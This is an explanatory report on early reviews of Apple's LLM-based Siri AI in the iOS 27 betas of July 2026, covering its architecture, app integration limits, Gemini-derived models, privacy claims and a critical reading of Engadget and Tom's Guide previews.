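# Early reviews of Siri AI in the iOS 27 betas, July 2026

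## What Siri AI is and how the July betas worked

Siri AI is a new version of Apple's voice assistant, rebuilt on large language models, which are programs that learn to understand and produce language from very large amounts of text. Apple announced it on 8 June 2026 as part of iOS 27, the new version of the iPhone's operating system, and released a public beta on 13 July. The old Siri, in iOS 26 and earlier, handled mainly short fixed commands. Siri AI holds a conversation, answers questions from the web, searches the owner's messages, mail, notes and photos, and carries out some tasks inside apps. The first hands-on reviews appeared around the July release and mostly describe one person's requests on one phone running unfinished software.

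### The 2024 promise and the delay

Apple first promised much of this in June 2024 at WWDC, its yearly conference for software developers. The new Siri was to have personal context, using the owner's messages, mail, notes, photos and calendar to answer requests. An owner could ask for flight details instead of searching the inbox. It was also to have on-screen awareness, the ability to read what the phone is displaying and act on it. Apple planned to ship both as part of Apple Intelligence, its name for its AI features. Gizmodo's *Apple F*cking Did It* (2026) recounts that writing tools and notification summaries arrived that autumn, but the new Siri did not. In 2025 Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, told The Wall Street Journal that the quality had not reached the level Apple needed and that the company had chosen to redesign the system.

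Mike Rockwell, who leads Siri's engineering, gave much the same explanation a year later, saying that earlier attempts had not met Apple's standards (Welch, 2026, *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*). Apple had already agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to settle a US class action over the delay, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*.

The redesign relied on an agreement with Google. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, the two companies announced a multi-year collaboration under which the next Apple Foundation Models, Apple's family of AI models, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). They also promised a more personalized Siri within the year.

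The June announcement also reversed an earlier position. At WWDC 2025, Federighi and Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, had dismissed the idea of a "bolted-on" chatbot, but now Siri had a chat app. When reporters asked what had changed, Federighi replied that Apple saw Siri as a conversational tool inside the system, not a separate chatbot. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote on the day of the announcement that he would believe the features when he saw them, given how the 2024 announcements had turned out, though he thought they at least looked feasible with current technology.

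### One request, step by step

In Apple's *Keynote* (2026), Rockwell had a photograph of a rock arch on the screen and asked Siri AI where it was. Siri AI identified a state beach in Santa Cruz. He then asked for his friend Jeff's new address, which Jeff had sent him but he had never saved. His last request was for directions to the arch with a stop at Jeff's. Apple staged and rehearsed the demonstration, so it isn't evidence that Siri AI is reliable, but the last request uses almost every part of the system.

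Users can start a request to Siri AI by saying "Hey Siri", holding the side button, opening the Siri app, or swiping down from the Dynamic Island, the black cut-out at the top of the screen, and typing. Questions about something in front of the phone go through Visual Intelligence, which identifies what the camera sees. In iOS 27, it is in a Siri mode of the Camera app.

The request then goes to software that Apple calls the system orchestrator. Federighi told reporters after the keynote that it sends each request to a model on the phone or on a server, depending on how complex the request is and how much personal context it needs (MacRumors, *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, 2026). The orchestrator can also use what is on the screen, such as the arch in Rockwell's example.

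Siri AI needs the on-device index, a searchable catalogue of the phone's contents, to work out what "Jeff's" refers to. Apple rebuilt the index, which is part of its Spotlight search feature, for iOS 27. The index is semantic, so it can match a request to a message by meaning even when the words differ. After the update, the phone catalogues everything already on it, then adds new items almost as soon as they arrive. Content from other companies' apps is included only if their developers connect the app to Spotlight.

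Siri AI uses what Apple calls its World Knowledge Service for facts that are not on the phone, such as opening hours or a concert date. The service fetches current information from the web, and a model on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system, then writes the answer.

Siri AI gets the route from the Maps app. It finds the directions action in the "app toolbox", a collection of actions that apps have made available, and runs it with the two places filled in. The reply appears in a bubble that grows out of the Dynamic Island. Pulling the bubble down opens a longer conversation where the user can ask follow-up questions. The Siri app saves the conversation, syncs it to the owner's other Apple devices, and by default deletes it after 30 days.

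### Why some actions are impossible

The toolbox holds only what app makers put into it through App Intents, Apple's framework for declaring the actions and data in an app that Siri may use. The Apple engineer Michael Gorbach called it the foundation for integrating an app with Siri, in a presentation that Cassinelli quotes in *App Intents Is The Foundation For Integrating Apps With Siri*. Apple also supplies schemas, which are standard templates for common kinds of action. In an example from Apple's *App schema domains*, once the developer of an email app ties one of its intents to the schema for creating a draft, the system can call that intent to get a new draft. A respondent in *Does Siri AI work with app Intents that don't fit any Schemas?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, compares a schema to a contract. It lets Siri AI match whatever wording an owner uses to the app's action,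 so nobody has to memorise a command.

The language model matches a request to one of the declared actions and fills in the details that action needs. The app's own code, not the model, then performs the action. If no declared action matches, the model can at most explain how to do the task by hand, even if it interprets the request correctly. Gizmodo's reviewer got such an explanation after asking to see the phone's free storage.

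An agent, an AI system that carries out a chain of steps by itself, can get around this by operating apps as a person would, reading the screen and pressing buttons. The Passwords app in iOS 27 does something close to that when it navigates a website in Safari, signs in and replaces a weak password. But for Siri AI, Apple describes only the route through the toolbox.

Willison guessed in June that models able to read the screen would spare developers from writing special code for Apple Intelligence. He can be only partly right, because reading a screen does not provide an action to run. Reading the screen may also depend partly on developers. In a developer session, Apple listed understanding on-screen context as one of three capabilities built on App Intents, along with accessing an app's content and taking action in the app.

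Developers disagree about how much this shuts out. In the forum thread *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, one developer used Apple's sample hiking app as a test. Its trails fit none of the published categories, so by this reading users cannot ask Siri to compare routes or pick one, and the app's developer can do nothing about it. That is probably too pessimistic about finding information. In another thread, *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, the engineer Divya Ravi advised a developer that app content can enter the semantic index without a matching schema. The developer then asked whether actions still need one of the fixed schemas, which is the harder restriction for anyone who wants Siri AI to do things in an app.

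App Intents was several years old, but outside developers had been able to use the iOS 27 version for only five weeks when the public beta appeared. A July failure in a third-party app may therefore reflect missing declarations in that app more than how well Siri AI understood the request.

### The models and their relation to Gemini

Five models do the work behind Apple Intelligence. Apple describes them in a technical overview:

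| Model | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the phone | General model with 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On phones with 12 GB of memory | Expressive voices and more accurate dictation; 20 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Everyday server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and multi-step use of tools |

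Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. Twenty billion would normally be too many to fit in a phone's working memory. Apple keeps the full Core Advanced model in the phone's storage and loads only the parts that suit a given request, between 1 and 4 billion parameters at a time.

Apple's in-house graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to its 2025 predecessor on 64.7 percent of text prompts and the predecessor on 8.7 percent. For the small on-phone model, the figures were 45.6 and 23.3 percent. Apple's earlier models were weak, and the comparisons measured written answers, not whether Siri AI finds the right message or completes a task in an app.

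Accounts of Google's role differ widely. Gizmodo's reviewer wrote that Gemini had given Siri a brain transplant, while The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* says Siri AI runs on a custom Gemini model of about 1.2 trillion parameters, licensed for a reported $1 billion a year. Federighi told reporters that Apple uses none of the Google Assistant, specifying that it uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers, none of Google's app code on the iPhone, and no Google Search as the basis for answers.

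Gemini helped shape the models that answer questions to Siri AI, but the questions do not go to the Gemini service that Google's customers use. In its June release on Apple Intelligence, Apple (2026) describes the models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said that Apple trained four of the five models on proprietary data and then refined them with outputs from Google's most capable Gemini models. This technique, called distillation, uses a stronger model's answers to train another model.

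Less is known about the fifth model, Cloud Pro. Subramanya said its quality was similar to that of Gemini's frontier models. Apple's overview does not give its parameter count or say whether its training started from a Gemini model. The Next Web's figure could describe Cloud Pro but not the models on the phone. The Next Web also reports that simple tasks run on the phone using Apple's own models.

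### Whether personal data leaves the phone

Gizmodo's reviewer also wrote that anything involving personal context is never sent to the cloud, but Apple's documents do not support such an absolute claim.

In the release that introduced Siri AI, Apple (2026) states that the Spotlight index and the app toolbox work entirely on the device. The catalogue of someone's messages and photos therefore stays on the phone. But the models that use what the index finds run both on the phone and on servers. In its privacy text of 14 September 2026, Apple writes that Apple Intelligence picks out the data a model needs for a task, that many tasks run wholly on the device, and that the phone may send a request to Private Cloud Compute when the task needs more computing power. In an earlier version of the text, Apple wrote that only data relevant to the request goes to the servers, and gave the example of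 an email that the owner wants proofread.

In Rockwell's request, then, his message history would stay where it was, but Jeff's address could go to a server if the orchestrator chose a server model to put the route together. Apple does not say which model handles which kind of personal request. It did say in the keynote that the image understanding behind the camera's Siri mode runs on Private Cloud Compute, so a photograph taken in that mode leaves the phone. The Apple Intelligence Report, under Privacy & Security in the Settings app, produces a log of the requests that the phone sent to Private Cloud Compute.

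The old Siri did not work entirely on the phone either. The February 2026 version of Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* lists contact names, family relationships and the names of people in Photos among the data a phone might send to Apple.

Apple promises that data sent to Private Cloud Compute is used only to answer the request, and that neither Apple nor anyone else can keep it or read it. Apple devices will communicate only with servers running software that Apple has cryptographically approved, and Apple publishes that software so that outside researchers can inspect it. This is a strong design, but Apple's promise differs from the one in Gizmodo's review.

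July testers had another reason to be careful. Cloud Pro runs in Google's data centres, the first time Apple has extended Private Cloud Compute beyond its own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* said the Google-hosted part would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer preview, but did not list which protections were still missing. Apple's own servers kept running alongside it (InfoQ, 2026), so the missing protections affected only the most demanding requests.

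### The betas and who could use them

Apple released the first developer beta, a test version for app makers, on the day of the announcement. The first public beta, open to anyone who signs up, followed on 13 July with Siri AI as its main attraction (Hall, 2026, *iOS 27 public beta is here with Siri AI*). This public beta was equivalent to the third developer beta, so reviewers using either one had essentially the same software. Developer beta 4 came out on 20 July, so reviews from late in the month may describe a newer version. Apple had also said it would keep improving the models during the beta period.

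Some users who installed the beta had to join a waiting list for Siri AI. One MacRumors reader complained of having been on it since Saturday morning. The phone then had to build its index, which could take a few days depending on how much data it held. If Siri AI failed to find an old message during the first days, the index might not have reached it yet, and testers would have to try again later to tell whether there was a real fault.

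iOS 27 runs on phones as old as the iPhone 11, but Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max, or any model from the iPhone 16 onwards. The 12 GB of memory required for the expressive voices and the better dictation narrows the choice to the iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone 17 Pro Max among the phones on sale that July, as TechSpot's *Apple's iOS 27 public beta arrives with Siri AI* (2026) points out. Two reviewers could thus have had different on-phone models under the same name, although Apple ties only voice and dictation features to the larger one. Some features that rely on servers, image generation among them, also have daily limits, which most paid iCloud+ plans raise.

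Siri AI worked only in English at first. Gizmodo's reviewer wrote that it was also limited to the United States, but this appears to be a mistake. MacRumors lists eight supported varieties of English (Australia, Canada, India, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States), and Apple's June releases do not restrict it to one country. A reviewer in London needed no special arrangement, because the United Kingdom is outside the European Union.

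Apple announced limits for China, where it was still working through regulatory requirements, and for the European Union, where Siri AI would not initially come to the iPhone or iPad. Gizmodo's reviewer attributed the EU limit to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms. Apple said it was looking for a way forward that preserved privacy and security. An iPhone owner in Dublin would not get Siri AI at launch, even though Irish English is on the list of supported languages. Mac and Vision Pro users in the EU would get it. Apple made conflicting statements about the Apple Watch on the same day. The Siri AI release excludes the watch in the EU, while Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) includes it.

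A reviewer in Italy could therefore use Siri AI normally on a Mac. It is harder to explain how one could use it on an iPhone there. In its releases, Apple announced developer testing on iOS without naming any excluded region, and described the EU limit as one on initial availability. The block may have applied to the autumn release and not to the developer betas, but Apple did not say so in those releases. It also did not explain whether the block would depend on the phone's location, the country of the owner's Apple account, or both.

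## Engadget's preview: "practical but plain"

Engadget's Mat Smith published his preview of iOS 27 on 15 July 2026, two days after the public beta came out. He called Siri AI "practical but plain". He thought it made ordinary tasks on the phone easier, but was a little disappointed that it offered nothing truly remarkable.

Smith was running a developer beta. He did not say which iPhone he had, how long he had used the beta or how often he tried each request. He probably had one of the phones with 12 GB of memory, since he commented on the adjustable voice and on much better dictation. Most of his results are single observations, which show that Siri AI managed a task at least once but not how often it would succeed.

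### Searching the phone

Smith found that Siri AI worked best when it used what was already on his iPhone. He pulled down the Siri panel and typed only "Black Clover", the title of an anime series. Siri AI showed the episode he had most recently been watching on Crunchyroll, an anime streaming service.

Siri AI could therefore find content in at least one app that Apple did not make. The result is weaker evidence that the language model understood him, because a series title is a distinctive keyword that a conventional search could match. Picking out the latest episode was more useful, but Crunchyroll may simply have put that episode in the index. Asking for the show he had been watching the night before, without giving its title, would have been a harder test.

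Smith had more trouble with email. He mainly reads his mail in Gmail, but Siri AI found delivery messages and updates only when he used Apple's Mail app. In June, Apple had used almost the same task, finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email, as an example of personal context. iPhone owners can work around the problem by adding their Gmail account to Apple's Mail app, but many Gmail users don't open that app.

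Smith relayed Apple's advice to leave the phone charging for longer while it builds the index. An unfinished index probably doesn't explain the Gmail failure, though, because Siri AI could find the same kind of message in Mail. He hoped that support for other companies' apps would improve. On 8 September, The New York Times reported that the developer version still could not read Gmail, according to PYMNTS's *Early Apple Siri AI Can’t Read Gmail or WhatsApp Messages*.

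Siri AI also found Smith's passport headshots and photos of his nieces. Finding the headshots depends on recognising a kind of picture, while finding his nieces depends on identifying particular people. Neither request was entirely new, since Apple had announced in October 2024 that users could search the Photos app by describing a picture in ordinary language (Apple, 2024). With Siri AI, Smith could make such a request without opening Photos first.

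### Timers and settings

Smith liked controlling timers, stopwatches and alarms through Siri AI instead of using widgets or navigating the Clock app. He acknowledged that this might be a personal quirk. The old Siri could also set timers and alarms, and he did not explain why he hadn't used it for them. The improvement may come as much from the new ways of opening Siri as from the new models.

Smith's requests about specific phone settings failed. Siri AI gave up immediately and did not open the setting, explain why it couldn't, or tell him which menu to look in. Smith does not name the settings, so other testers cannot repeat his requests.

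This was a strange mistake because Apple said in the same October 2024 announcement that the old Siri could answer thousands of questions about the features and settings of Apple products, such as how to share a Wi-Fi password. A missing action could explain why Siri AI didn't open a menu, but not why it failed to give directions, as it had for Gizmodo's reviewer.

### The camera

The Siri mode in the Camera app sits between the photo and panorama modes. When the user taps the shutter button, Siri AI analyses the picture. Smith tried it on a hexagonal pen from the Japanese retailer Muji, and it identified the pen down to the nib size. It failed to recognise a Tiki cup from Ikea.

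The nib size is an impressive detail unless it was printed on the pen for the model to read, and Smith doesn't say whether it was. The cup may also have been harder to find online than the pen, since he describes it as unique. One pen and one cup are too few to show what kinds of object the camera handles well.

Smith could also ask follow-up questions about a picture. He got help identifying a plant, though he does not report checking the answer, and he had Siri AI add the dates on a poster to his calendar. Adding the dates was the most complete task in his preview, because Siri AI had to read the image, identify the events and create entries in another app.

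Apple had used the same task as an example at WWDC, according to iGeeksBlog's *Here are all the new Apple Intelligence features in iOS 27*. Smith's success is still useful evidence because it happened outside Apple's demonstration. He does not say how many dates the poster contained or whether he had to correct any.

### Controls, voice and writing

Smith found the Siri swipe from the Dynamic Island neatly designed but cramped to use, because it sits between two existing gestures. Swiping down from the top right of an iPhone already opens Control Center, and swiping down from the left opens notifications. He hoped he would get used to it.

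He saw more room for improvement in the Siri app. Its history leaves out timers and other simple tasks, which he thought was clever. But when he uploaded an image, the app showed no thumbnail or confirmation, so he tried to upload the same image several times.

After half an hour with the beta, a user described a similar fault in *Experience with Siri AI*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. Images pasted into Siri AI did not appear, even though the paste had worked. Some of Smith's uploads may also have worked without appearing, but he writes that his attempts produced no result, so he could have run into a real upload failure. He expected Apple to fix the missing thumbnail easily.

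Smith liked being able to adjust the expressiveness and pace of Siri's voice, because he finds most voice assistants either too chipper or too slow. But the feature worked only in US English, with one male and one female voice.

"Write with Siri" is a button that expands from the Dynamic Island when the user is writing. It can draft a text from a description or change an existing one. Smith considered it a significant improvement on Apple's earlier writing tools, mainly because he no longer had to switch between interfaces to polish a draft. He did not quote a draft or discuss how much he had to rewrite.

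In Mail and Messages, Siri AI can also imitate how a user normally writes to a particular person. Smith's example, someone who sends bullet points to a manager, is Apple's own from the June release, so his account of the feature reads more like a description than a test. His one complaint was that it does not work in other companies' apps.

### What he liked outside Siri

Smith gave his warmest praise to a feature of the Shortcuts app, which is separate from Siri and automates tasks on the phone. Users can now describe an automation in plain language, and Apple Intelligence assembles the steps. Smith called this a game-changer. He had three shortcuts running, each set up in minutes, and he suggested one that turns on Wi-Fi when the phone detects that its owner is at home. Users can also adjust a finished shortcut without dealing with its technical details.

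Apple presents this feature, called Describe a Shortcut, as part of Apple Intelligence, along with the photo tools that Smith tried. Extend adds new image area around a subject, and Spatial Reframing changes the apparent camera angle after the photo is taken. He thought the results were sometimes elegant and subtle, but depending on the original photo, the tools could also make a person look like a blocky character from a 1990s video game. The reframing tool also had difficulty reproducing text.

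Smith writes that the improved dictation is not a Siri AI feature, but Apple lists it among the Siri AI features on its most powerful phones. It works wherever the user can dictate text, and the user doesn't need to open Siri. Smith found it much better at punctuation and formatting. He also found that transcripts of long Voice Memos with several speakers were far more accurate and arrived significantly faster.

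His preview also covers changes that have little to do with Siri AI. The new city guides in Maps covered only London and Paris among the cities near him, and he noticed that the system was generally faster, even on a developer beta.

### How practical Siri AI was

Apple had been promoting its AI as practical before Smith tried it. At the June keynote, Federighi said some companies seemed to be "pursuing AI for the sake of AI", according to MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward'* (2026). Smith similarly credits Apple with putting everyday usefulness ahead of flashy gimmicks. He concludes that Siri AI is meant to be a better assistant for the things people actually do on their phones, and that it is succeeding.

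His successes partly support this. Siri AI found a passport photo, set a timer and copied dates from a poster, which are all ordinary tasks. But he did not time them or repeat them with the old Siri or by hand, so any time saved is his impression.

The failures weaken the "practical" half of the verdict more than their number suggests. An unrecognised Tiki cup matters little, but finding a delivery message or a setting is an everyday job that a practical assistant should do. Someone who reads mail only in the Gmail app would run into the first of these problems whenever they asked about a parcel. Smith's best evidence of saved effort is the three shortcuts, which he made without Siri. "Practical" therefore describes iOS 27 as a whole better than it describes Siri AI by itself.

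Smith thought the public beta was worth trying mainly for people who regularly used a voice assistant or had never managed to get shortcuts to work.

His colleagues Devindra Hardawar and Nathan Ingraham discussed the betas on the site's podcast the same week. The summary of the episode, *Is Siri AI actually useful in iOS 27 and macOS Golden Gate?*, describes Siri AI as seeming "genuinely useful" and potentially less annoying than Microsoft's Copilot. This agrees with Smith, but the summary gives no example requests to support it.

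### How plain it was

Smith never says which remarkable feature he had hoped for. He notes that Siri AI doesn't attempt to write film scripts or code complex apps, but he seems to approve of leaving those out. He also compares Apple's approach with the way Google has built Gemini into Android, but doesn't report giving both assistants the same request. He isn't quite consistent about the competition, writing near the beginning that Apple has substantially caught up with its rivals and near the end that Siri AI still has a lot of catching up to do.

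Most of Smith's examples fit the word "plain". Setting timers, searching photos, getting help with writing and identifying objects were all familiar uses of a phone by July 2026, and Siri AI mostly made them more convenient. The exception is searching the phone's own contents, which is arguably the most distinctive feature in his preview when it works. Smith points out that the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT can't do this because they are not part of the iPhone's software.

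He also does not report trying several of the more ambitious features Apple had announced. His preview doesn't mention asking Siri AI about what was on the screen, asking it for current information from the web, or making a request that combined a private message with a route in Maps, as Rockwell's demonstration did. Those features might have disappointed him too, but his examples are not enough to judge whether Siri AI as a whole was plain.

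Smith writes that the shortage of remarkable features makes sense if Apple wants people to focus on the Siri makeover and, he assumes, on its reliability. He cites no statement from Apple to support that assumption.

Federighi's 2025 explanation for the delay, which he also gave in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview*, somewhat supports the guess because it was about quality. But Rockwell's account a year later suggests that Apple rebuilt Siri at least partly to make it more ambitious. Chris Smith, in *Apple explains why the big Siri AI revamp took so long*, quotes him as saying that Apple had a first version working, built on top of the original Siri, but felt that it did not deliver the experience the company wanted.

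Mat Smith's tests do little to support the defence. He did not repeat the same requests often enough to measure reliability, and in two of the faults he found, Siri did not tell the user what had gone wrong. If an assistant cannot open a setting and does not explain why, the user cannot tell whether to rephrase the request, wait for indexing to finish or give up.

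## Tom's Guide: three articles from June and July

John Velasco, a phones editor who had used Google's Gemini for more than a year, found Siri AI "nowhere near" as capable as Gemini in Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI*, published on 20 June 2026. On 14 July, he wrote in *iOS 27 public beta hands-on preview* that Apple was no longer just playing catch-up in AI. His colleague Kaycee Hill recommended seven features in *I've been testing Siri AI in iOS 27 for 3 weeks*, published on 21 July.

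Velasco's opinion seems to have changed a great deal in less than four weeks. But his main complaint in June, that Siri AI could not place an order in another company's app, still applied in July.

### A week in June

Velasco spent his first week with the developer beta on an iPhone 17 Pro, one of the phones that run Apple's larger on-phone model. His most impressive result came when he asked Siri AI to find the efficiency results in his review of an electric car, the 2026 Audi RS e-tron GT, and compare them with those of the Lucid Air Touring, which he had also tested. Siri AI made no mistakes and saved him from looking up the pages in Safari.

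Velasco could check this answer unusually well because he had written the reviews. But this was only one comparison, and it used public web pages, so it provides little evidence of how well Siri AI handles private messages or mail.

Velasco also had Siri AI create calendar events from emails in both Gmail and Apple's Mail app. This worked in Gmail because he already had the email open, so Siri AI could take the details from the screen. Smith had trouble with Gmail because he wanted Siri AI to find a message for him, which depends on the on-device index. Gmail users may therefore have to find an email themselves before Siri AI can help with it.

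Other requests went less well. When the phone suggested creating a reminder in Messages, Velasco had to type all the details himself after selecting the suggestion. The camera gave him useful information about a weed in his garden and the fuel that a test car needed, but Siri AI often stumbled over follow-up questions. He missed the continuous conversation he could have with Gemini Live, the spoken version of Google's assistant.

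Siri AI also failed at two creative tasks. It couldn't put a beach in the background of a photo of a Subaru Trailseeker that Velasco gave it, or make basic adjustments to the photo inside the Siri app. Nor could it turn a PDF of a new car's window sticker into an infographic of the car's specifications and price, a task he gives to Gemini.

In June, Apple promised that people using iOS 27 could change an image in Image Playground, its image-making app, by describing the change. It also gave editing and sharing a set of photos as an example of what Siri AI could do across apps. Velasco's request was different because he uploaded a single photo to the Siri app and wanted a new background. Still, he had reason to expect more than a refusal, though he doesn't say whether Siri AI pointed him to another app.

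### The DoorDash order

Velasco's most demanding test was ordering from the doughnut chain Dunkin' through the delivery app DoorDash. Gemini had done this on his Samsung Galaxy S26, but Siri AI could not.

He appears to be referring to an order from March, described in Tom's Guide's *I just asked Gemini on the Galaxy S26 to order Dunkin' Donuts* (2026). He used one voice command to ask for a large coffee with skim milk and banana syrup, and a glazed doughnut. Gemini prepared the order correctly in about two and a half minutes, and the delivery arrived 24 minutes after his request.

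Gemini worked as an agent here. According to Google, it runs the app in a virtual window on the phone, with no access to the rest of the device. This lets it choose items and fill the cart on the same screens a person would use.

Velasco's June claim that Gemini had handled the entire checkout is probably an exaggeration. Google's illustration of the feature shows a notification that the order is ready for the user to complete in DoorDash, and SamMobile (2026) reported in March that Gemini stops just before payment. Gemini could still prepare an order for the user to pay for, while Siri AI could not prepare one at all.

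The choice of DoorDash also favoured Gemini, because Google had limited the feature to selected food, grocery and ride apps, and DoorDash was one of them. Both assistants could have failed in an unsupported app. Gemini's advantage is that it can work in the background while the phone's owner does something else, rather than that it is fast. Velasco guessed in March that he could have placed the order himself in under 30 seconds.

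So the test is better evidence of what the two systems could do than of how much time they saved. Many iPhone owners would be annoyed more often by having to fill in a reminder by hand, as Velasco did.

Velasco blamed the DoorDash failure largely on outside developers, who had not yet built the necessary integrations. But if the developer in *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27* was right about Apple's fixed categories, some companies had no way to build those integrations.

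In June, DoorDash launched Ask DoorDash, a chatbot inside its own app that builds a cart from a description, a photo or a recipe link (Quartz, 2026). In the markets where it was available, iPhone owners could describe what they wanted to eat instead of scrolling through menus, but they had to use DoorDash's chatbot rather than Siri.

The limitation lasted well beyond July. Levytam (2026) reported on 3 November, in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*, that developers could begin internal testing of custom app actions and multi-step skills but could not submit them to the App Store until spring. Hardy (2026), in *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta*, likewise wrote that developers could begin connecting their apps to Siri AI with the new beta. If a DoorDash order depends on these tools, iPhone owners will have to wait for it until at least spring 2027.

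### Developer beta 3

Velasco used developer beta 3 for his July article. He wrote that nothing in iOS 27 stood out more than Siri AI, and he praised its ability to recognize what was on the screen. When he read an email or exchanged texts, for example, the phone offered to create a calendar invitation with one tap, using the time and place in the conversation.

This was not entirely new, because he had already made calendar events from emails in June. It also may not be a Siri AI feature. Apple describes one-tap suggestions in Messages, along with suggestions in Mail, in its release on the rest of Apple Intelligence. A suggestion that appears unasked does not show that Siri AI can understand a request.

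In his next example, Velasco told Siri AI to grab the hashtags from an Instagram post, which saved him from selecting and copying the text by hand. Siri AI had to identify the post he meant and separate the hashtags from everything else on the screen. In Tom's Guide's *I tried the new Siri AI features*, Hill recommends almost the same task, asking Siri to copy the caption under a post.

Siri AI could copy visible text from Instagram, so it was less confined to Apple's apps than Velasco's complaints might suggest. But copying text doesn't require Instagram to do anything, while ordering through DoorDash requires the app to find a restaurant, choose the right options and add them to a cart.

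Velasco's best Siri test in July was in a car, through CarPlay, which puts iPhone apps on a car's display. He dictated a note with his first thoughts about a vehicle he was reviewing, and a few minutes later he asked Siri to add a detail to it. Siri AI found the right note and updated it. It also arranged the text under a title with bullet points, which he could read on his iPhone after parking.

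To do this, Siri AI had to connect "that note" to the earlier dictation, then change the existing note instead of creating another. Drivers would want this sort of follow-up, and it's a more demanding use of context than continuing an open conversation. Velasco had written in June that Siri AI often had trouble with follow-ups, so the result is encouraging.

However, it doesn't show that Apple had fixed the earlier problem. His June complaint involved questions about camera images, and he doesn't report repeating those in July. The note was also only minutes old, and one from the previous week would have been harder to find among several notes about similar cars. Reliability matters more in a car than at a desk, because a driver can't safely read the note to check that Siri AI has changed the right one.

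Velasco also liked Siri's more natural voice in the car. The main thing missing was live traffic information, which Siri AI could not retrieve when he asked. He doesn't quote his question or describe the response, so it is unclear whether Siri AI lacked access to the data or misunderstood him. Drivers are likely to ask about traffic more often than about a saved note.

Velasco gives the DoorDash order as an example of the complex tasks that Siri AI still could not do because it lacked support for other companies' apps. He does not describe trying the order again.

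Developer beta 3 had brought one small change by then. Cult of Mac's *Siri AI can now talk to your iPhone apps* reported on 8 July that Siri AI could retrieve live data from a few electric car apps after asking the owner for permission. The developer Max Weinbach could check a Tesla's battery level through Tessie, a third-party app, but not through Tesla's own app. Another developer succeeded with Ford's official app, and at least one tester could not get the feature to work with their car. Even where it worked, Siri AI was reading a battery level, which is much simpler than assembling a food order.

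### Hill's seven features

Hill's list is harder to use as evidence about Siri AI because more than half of it covers other features. She had previously used Siri mainly for kitchen timers and the weather. She understood why some people found the update underwhelming, but she thought Siri had undeniably become a better assistant.

Apple announced Siri AI and the other new Apple Intelligence features in separate releases on 8 June. Sorting Hill's seven by those releases gives three for Siri AI and four for the rest of Apple Intelligence:

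| Feature on Hill's list | What it does | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Siri app | Keeps earlier requests and answers | Siri AI |
| Reframe | Changes the viewpoint of a photo | Apple Intelligence, in Photos |
| Visual Intelligence | Makes a calendar entry from a photographed poster or invitation | Siri AI |
| Message backgrounds | Generates a picture to put behind a conversation | Apple Intelligence, through Image Playground |
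| Extend | Adds scenery beyond the edges of a photo | Apple Intelligence, in Photos |
| Automations | Builds a shortcut from a written description | Apple Intelligence, in Shortcuts |
| Nutritional insights | Assesses a photographed meal | Siri AI |

Visual Intelligence and nutritional insights are the least certain entries. Apple describes both as part of Siri AI and puts the nutrition feature in the Camera app's Siri mode, but Hill tells readers to take a photo and tap its information button, which doesn't require speaking or typing to Siri. She says the nutrition feature gives an overall assessment of a dish, not an exact calorie count, and can warn that a meal is heavily processed. She does not name a meal she tried or check an assessment against a label.

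Her favourite was Reframe, which she called the biggest game-changer in iOS 27. She writes that Siri uses AI to extend the picture and recentre the shot. This is misleading because Reframe is a Photos tool that people operate by dragging the picture, and extending photos is mainly the function of a different tool.

Reframe and Extend solve different problems. Someone would use Reframe to see more of the side of a car, and Extend to fill in a bumper that the photographer had cut off.

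In Tom's Guide's *The 3 new iOS 27 AI tools*, Hill correctly describes Reframe and Extend as parts of Photos, along with Clean Up, which removes unwanted objects. 9to5Mac also treats the three as Photos features, separate from Siri AI. Since Hill knew the difference, the mistake in her list may just be loose use of the name Siri for all of Apple's AI.

Apple announced language and EU limits for Siri AI but not for the photo tools, and it listed French among the languages for Apple Intelligence. A French speaker in Paris might therefore be able to use Hill's favourite feature but not the assistant in the article's headline. Apple also planned to release Siri AI to the public as a beta, a label it did not give the photo tools.

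Hill reports no failures with any of the seven features. That is understandable in a list of recommendations, but it means readers can't tell how often the features work. In her article on the photo tools, she concedes that they won't always fix everything perfectly. In August, Hays (2026) wrote in *How to Extend a Photo on Your iPhone with iOS 27* that Extend does not work on every photo.

It is also unclear how long Hill tested the features. Her headline gives three weeks, but the line below it gives one. One week would roughly match the time since the public beta came out, while three would mean she started on an earlier developer version. She doesn't say which phone or beta she used.

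Hill's shorter list in *I tried the new Siri AI features* is more relevant to the assistant because all three tasks are requests to Siri. They are copying an Instagram caption, finding photos from a description (such as pictures of the owner on a cruise ship), and adding an appointment from an email to the calendar. Hill calls the calendar request her favourite shortcut, which suggests she uses it regularly, but she presents the tasks mainly as instructions and doesn't say how often they succeeded.

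### Why Velasco's verdict changed

Velasco based his July conclusion on much more than Siri AI. He compared two iPhone 17 models, one running iOS 26 and the other the new beta, and found that apps opened faster on the beta. Google Maps opened in 0.53 seconds instead of 0.88. Safari, Photos and Camera opened between 0.01 and 0.07 seconds faster, a difference few people would notice. He does not explain how he timed the launches or whether he repeated them.

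He also liked being able to turn loyalty and gym cards into Wallet passes, split a restaurant bill from a photo of the receipt, and build shortcuts by describing them. Safari's automatic tab grouping helped him find articles he had opened days before. These improvements are useful, but they don't show that Siri AI had caught up with Gemini.

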